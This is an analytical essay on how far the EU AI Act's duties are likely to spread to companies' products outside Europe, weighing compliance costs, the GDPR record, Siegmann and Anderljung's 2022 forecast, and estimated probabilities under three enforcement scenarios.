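A company that obeys the AI Act in Europe will usually limit a duty to Europe if it can do so cheaply. How cheaply it can do so varies widely between duties, mainly because they apply at different stages of making a product. Siegmann and Anderljung describe the usual order, in which a developer collects data, trains a model on it, adapts the model to a use, tests it and puts it behind an interface. Every later step depends on the data, so following a data rule only in Europe means building the product twice. To follow an interface rule only in Europe, a company can show a few lines of text to European visitors alone.

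### Sorting the duties

| Duty | When the work happens | Can a company limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy for a model's training data | Before training | Hardly, without training a second model |
| Testing the most capable models and protecting them from theft | Before and after release, on one model | Hardly, though it can release the model elsewhere first |
| Public summary of training data | At release | No, because anyone can read it |
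| Data quality, accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems | During development | With difficulty, unless it already builds regional versions |
| Logging and risk management for high-risk systems | Mostly once, when the company sets them up | Yes, but the saving may be small |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems | Once for the controls, constantly for the reviewers | The reviewers easily, the controls less so |
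| Machine-readable marks on AI output | Whenever the system produces something | Yes, but unmarked files can reach Europe |
| Chatbot notices | In the interface | Easily |
| Deepfake labels, signs and rights assessments | Where somebody uses the system | Easily |
| Prohibited practices | Not applicable | Easily, by withdrawing the product from Europe |

Deployers can confine nearly all of their duties to the EU. In an example from 高, a shop whose cameras read customers' expressions has to put up a visible sign. A chain with branches in Lyon and Lima needs the sign only in Lyon. The Commission is drafting a form for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers of high-risk systems must complete before using them. According to Uuk, this duty applies from 2 December 2027, and deployers will have to send the results to their national authority. A lender with borrowers in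 Spain and Kenya could fill in the form only for those in Spain, since it would have no authority in Kenya to send one to.

### What three duties cost

The company in Seoul applied a European rule everywhere when doing so cost less than running a separate version for Europe. The same comparison works for the AI Act. The table uses invented figures for three companies that each make too much profit in Europe to consider leaving.

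| | Protecting a model from theft | Human review of hiring scores | Chatbot notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying in Europe | €40 million | €3 million | €20,000 |
| Extending the duty to everyone else | €0 | €8 million | €100,000 |
| Running a separate version for Europe | €200 million | €0.5 million | €10,000 |
| **Total, comply everywhere** | €40 million | €11 million | €120,000 |
| **Total, comply in Europe only** | €240 million | €3.5 million | €30,000 |

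The company in the first column develops a general-purpose model. If it guarded only the copy that serves Europeans, a thief could steal the European model by taking an identical copy from another country. To limit the duty to Europe, the developer would have to train a separate model for that market. It therefore protects the one model that everybody uses.

The second company is a recruitment agency that built its own hiring tool. It spends €2 million of the €3 million on software controls that let a person inspect and overrule a score, and €1 million on the people who do so for European applicants. Reviewers for all other applicants would cost €8 million, so the agency hires none for them. It may still leave the controls in the worldwide version, since removing them saves nothing. A recruiter in Brazil could then overrule a score but would not have time to do so.

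The third company runs an online shop and expects to lose €100,000 in sales abroad if it shows its chatbot notice there, because some customers give up when they learn they are talking to a machine. So it shows the notice only to Europeans. But Siegmann and Anderljung point out that customers may come to prefer companies that disclose their chatbots. If the notice instead brought in €30,000 of extra sales abroad, showing it to everyone would leave the shop €10,000 better off overall.

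A duty to test a model is easier to confine to Europe than a duty to protect it, because a developer can launch later in Europe than elsewhere. If the tests take six weeks and a six-week delay outside Europe would cost €30 million, the developer can avoid that cost by launching in the United States immediately and in Europe after the tests. Americans would then use the model for six weeks before the tests were finished. Companies that withheld AI products from Europe in 2024 and 2025 showed that they can accept different launch dates. Developers do have reasons to test before any launch, including their own safety frameworks, but those reasons would exist without the Act.

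### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. They worked from the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no rules for general-purpose models. They compared the same costs as the examples above and added that a separate version may need a second set of documents to meet other countries' rules.

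They therefore expected the Act to spread furthest where a company makes one product for the world and a change would alter its basic design. Medical devices were their clearest case, because manufacturers usually design one device to satisfy both European and American regulators, and a different version might need new clinical studies. They also thought duties on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were good candidates, because a company pays for much of that work once.

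They thought rules on credit scoring, policing and public benefits were less likely to spread, since lenders and governments mostly buy or build systems for one country. They also noticed that the Act could prevent its own spread, because the draft required training data to suit the place where a company would use the system. If regulators read this as a demand for European data, a company would have to train a separate European version and would have no reason to sell that version in Chile.

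| Part of the draft Act | Forecast of spread through companies | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, machinery and toys | Likely | Untested, since the duties start in August 2028 |
| Hiring and worker management | Plausible | Untested, since the duties start in December 2027 |
| Credit scoring, education, policing, infrastructure | Unlikely | Untested, with the same start date |
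| General-purpose models | Likely for some, depending partly on whether the final Act covered them | The Act covers them; published documents have spread, but there is no public evidence of changed testing |
| Chatbot notices and content labels | Weak, unless customers value them | In force since August 2026, with no good evidence yet from users abroad |
| Prohibited practices | Unlikely, except perhaps for manipulative recommendation systems | Mostly in force since February 2025, with no known spread |

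The main prediction, about high-risk systems, is still untested after more than four years because of the postponements. The forecast about general-purpose models has partly held up. Developers publish the training summaries the final Act requires, and anyone can read them. But the forecast depended on changes deep in the model, and no developer is known to have changed its training because of the Act.

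ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have published training summaries. Siegmann and Anderljung had doubted that companies in China would adopt European rules, because the dominant ones mostly did not operate abroad and those that did already sold different products there. Their prediction already looks too cautious, although publishing these summaries is a small change in conduct.

The paper was too optimistic about foreign legislatures. It suggested that the requirements for high-risk systems might become the international gold standard, and that this could be the Act's most important effect. Few countries have copied those requirements, and the EU itself has postponed them. The paper also rated the EU's regulatory capacity as high. That was fair as to writing rules, but many governments have been slow to set up the authorities that enforce them.

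Some of the optimism came from the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung cited a 2019 Princeton student thesis, which found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans the right both to have their data deleted and to move it elsewhere. Frankenreiter found that only 7% of American sites offered Americans most of nine GDPR items. The two figures measure different things, but a forecaster who had started from the second would probably have expected less spread.

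Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, also expected the Act's influence to vary by sector. According to AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026), he thought transparency rules would change behavior only slightly and most bans would not spread beyond the EU. The evidence so far is consistent with both expectations, but there is little of it on the transparency rules, which are only four months old.

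### The risk of exporting a product-safety law

Marco Almada and Anca Radu doubt that the Act's spread would benefit people elsewhere. According to AI World's summary, they argue that the Act relies on product-safety law rather than fundamental rights law, so countries and companies that adopt it may end up with weaker protection than the EU wants.

Product-safety law was designed for products like toasters. A manufacturer estimates how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, reduces the risk to an acceptable level, documents the work and puts the CE mark on the product to declare that it meets EU rules. This method suits a medical scanner that might miss a tumor, but it is much harder to apply to a hiring tool that makes thousands of slightly unfair decisions, none serious enough to look like an accident. The writers of technical standards would also have to decide how much unfairness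 is acceptable, which courts and parliaments decide in most countries.

Misplaced trust in the CE mark could cause harm abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung report that buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the mark as a sign of quality. An employer in Sydney might buy a hiring tool with the mark and assume that somebody else had checked it for discrimination against older applicants, when the manufacturer had mostly checked its own work. A government could make the same mistake by copying the Act instead of strengthening its own laws against discrimination.

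Lasmar Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, also attribute practical and theoretical problems to the law's design, and expect the EU to have to address them both in implementing the Act and in later legislation. The rights assessment, one place where the Act goes beyond product safety, falls on the organisations that deploy a system, and they can easily limit it to Europe. Manufacturers meet the product-safety duties during development, so these are harder to limit. If companies do what costs them least, people outside Europe will get the logs and accuracy tests but not the assessment of how the system affects their rights.

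This objection is weaker in practice than in theory because few countries have copied the Act. A company that follows the Act abroad must still obey local law, and an Australian employer remains liable for discrimination whatever mark the software carries. The objection would matter most in a country that lacks strong discrimination law and adopts the Act as a substitute.

### How far the GDPR record carries over

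The GDPR evidence applies most directly to chatbot notices and content labels. Websites can tell visitors apart by location, and only 28% of global sites showed a consent banner in all ten countries tested. Companies can tell chatbot users apart in the same way, so notices will probably not spread much more widely unless customers like them or other countries require them.

The comparison with the GDPR is less direct for general-purpose models. The GDPR covers millions of websites, most of which will never hear from a regulator, whereas only a few dozen developers make widely used models and a handful make the most capable ones. Their closest GDPR equivalents are Meta and WhatsApp, which Ireland has fined repeatedly. Suppliers of hiring software are more like the ordinary company under the GDPR, for which a fine is a remote possibility. National authorities will supervise most of these suppliers,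 and there are far too many to watch closely.

Outsiders could also see much of what websites did. Researchers counted trackers and reject buttons without asking permission, but loading a page doesn't show whether an AI developer skipped a safety test.

The difference in expected penalties can be very large. In the earlier example, a breach known to the regulator had a 10% chance of leading to a fine that survived appeal. A missing training summary is almost certain to be discovered, so with a €300 million fine, the expected penalty is close to €30 million. If a skipped test has a 5% chance of being discovered, the overall chance of a fine falls to 0.5% and the expected penalty to €1.5 million. The Commission's power to inspect models and the AI Office's channel for whistleblowers should make discovery more likely, but nobody yet knows by how much. Until then, developers have a much stronger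 reason to publish documents than to change what they do in the lab.

Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, so companies should learn more from its first decision than they did from most GDPR fines. National authorities issue those fines, and a Slovak fine is weak evidence of how the Dutch authority will behave.

The GDPR has no close parallel to companies that build products on another company's AI model. A website owner can easily remove a tracker, but a company whose customer service bot runs on someone else's model can't retrain that model. Any change the developer makes during training passes into thousands of products around the world, whose makers never decided to follow European law. Siegmann and Anderljung thought these customers might also push for such changes, since it can be hard to build a compliant hiring tool on a model whose developer won't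 explain how it works. But they noted that developers can instead prohibit high-risk uses. In 2022, for example, OpenAI's usage rules barred customers from using GPT-3 to help decide who gets credit, jobs or housing. A developer with such a rule is less exposed to the high-risk duties and has less reason to adapt its model to them.

Both laws are hard to enforce against companies that have nothing in Europe. Czerniawski's research, as summarized by AI World, found that enforcing the GDPR outside the member states has been persistently difficult, and he argues that the AI Act faces similar limits. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first requests for information show that it expects model providers to have appointed a representative. A representative gives the office a contact but no assets to seize, and a provider that behaves like Clearview AI won't appoint one.

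### Three futures

The table gives forecasts under three scenarios. In the first, the Commission and the national authorities issue no decision against any company by the end of 2027. In the second, the Commission imposes one large fine on a model developer or restricts its model. In the third, the EU postpones the high-risk duties again. The second and third could both happen, so each column assumes that only its own event occurs.

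Each percentage is a rough estimate of the chance that, by the end of 2028, a duty will have led most of the large companies bound by it to change what people outside Europe get. The estimates are inferences from the evidence on the GDPR, the AI Act and other laws, and no study has tested them.

| Duty | No decision by the end of 2027 | One large fine or restriction | Further postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
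| Publishing training summaries | 85% | 95% | 80% |
| Testing and protecting the most capable models | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | 45% | 55% | 40% |
| Design of high-risk systems (logs, data checks, accuracy) | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| Chatbot notices | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Human reviewers, deepfake labels, signs and rights assessments | 5% | 5% | under 5% |
| Prohibited practices | 5% | 10% | 5% |

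### If nobody is fined by the end of 2027

Developers would probably keep publishing training summaries, since a missing one is easy to notice and writing one takes little work. The quality would probably stay poor. The AI Accountability Lab gave most summaries a C, and without an enforcement decision there would be no penalty for a vague one. The main reason to doubt that developers would keep publishing is that websites used fewer outside vendors for only a few months after the GDPR took effect. Some developers might likewise stop writing summaries for minor models once the AI Office seemed unlikely to penalize them.

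The Act is much less likely to change how companies test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic may well improve their testing after their models' hacks, but the hacks themselves, customers and the American government would all be more likely causes than a regulator that had taken no decision in 17 months.

The duty to mark AI-generated content is more likely to spread than the other transparency duties because files made outside Europe can end up there. Many large developers have also signed the code on marking. The estimate is still below 50%, partly because OpenAI was marking images in 2024, before the duty existed, so the Act can explain only part of the practice. Developers could also let business customers outside Europe switch the marks off.

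By the end of 2027, the duties for hiring and credit software would have applied for only about four weeks, too short a time for a lack of enforcement to mean much. Companies' behavior in 2028 would depend on whether they expected national authorities to act. New York's hiring law is the nearest precedent, and its weak enforcement produced very few public audits. Still, some suppliers would build logs and better documentation into a single worldwide product, because maintaining two versions costs more than it saves. The Commission estimated in 2021 that the high-risk duties would add 6% to 10% to the cost of developing a system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. A supplier that pays most of this cost once has little to gain from a second version, but one that spends most of it on staff will limit the duty to Europe.

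### If the Commission imposes one large fine or restriction

If the Commission opens the formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic that Stanciuc describes, any fine would concern how the companies assess and test their models. Other developers would probably change their own procedures in response, as French websites added reject buttons after the penalties against Google and Meta. Developers normally test one model for the whole world, so people in Canada and Nigeria would benefit too.

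Fines for other breaches would do less for users abroad. After the French cookie decisions, Google changed its banner across the EU, and three years later global sites still tracked Californians far more than Germans. A fine over chatbot notices would probably also lead to more notices in Europe and few elsewhere, so the estimate for notices rises by only five points.

An order to restrict a model might also have less effect outside Europe than a fine. A developer can obey the order by withdrawing the model from Europe and selling it everywhere else, as companies have already done with other products. It can't avoid a fine for careless testing that way unless it leaves Europe altogether. If the aim is to change conduct worldwide, an order to fix a model is more useful than an order to remove it.

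The estimate for testing is only 50% for several reasons. Courts could annul the decision, as a Luxembourg court did with Amazon's fine, or hold that the Act does not cover research before release. Breaches would remain hard to detect, so a developer might respond with longer reports rather than more testing. The effect could also fade, as it did among American paper mills in the second year after a fine.

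Hiring software would hardly be affected, because most of its suppliers answer to national authorities, not the AI Office. A well-known fine might affect smaller firms mainly by reminding them that the law exists, which is how Thornton and colleagues explained why American factories responded to penalties against others.

### If the EU postpones more duties

Another delay would mostly affect high-risk systems. Suppliers that stopped preparing before the first postponement saved money, and a second one would encourage the rest to wait. Contracts with European customers would keep some suppliers working, but those customers would be less interested in compliance as their deadline moved. The low estimate is based on this reasoning and on the Thomson Reuters Foundation's finding that few companies had policies for human review of AI decisions, not on direct evidence of what suppliers did after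 the first delay.

Each postponement also lets more products go on sale under the old rules and keep their exemption, which a later start date can't undo.

The duties on models would probably survive such a delay almost unchanged. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties and strengthened the AI Office in the same law, so developers probably wouldn't take a second delay as a sign of general weakness. The estimates for the model duties are slightly lower because some developers still might.

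Suspending the Commission's power to fine model developers would return them to their position before August 2026, and the estimate for summaries should then fall to about 50%. Many existing summaries would stay online and some developers would keep publishing them, but developers' record from that time suggests that new models would often be released without one.
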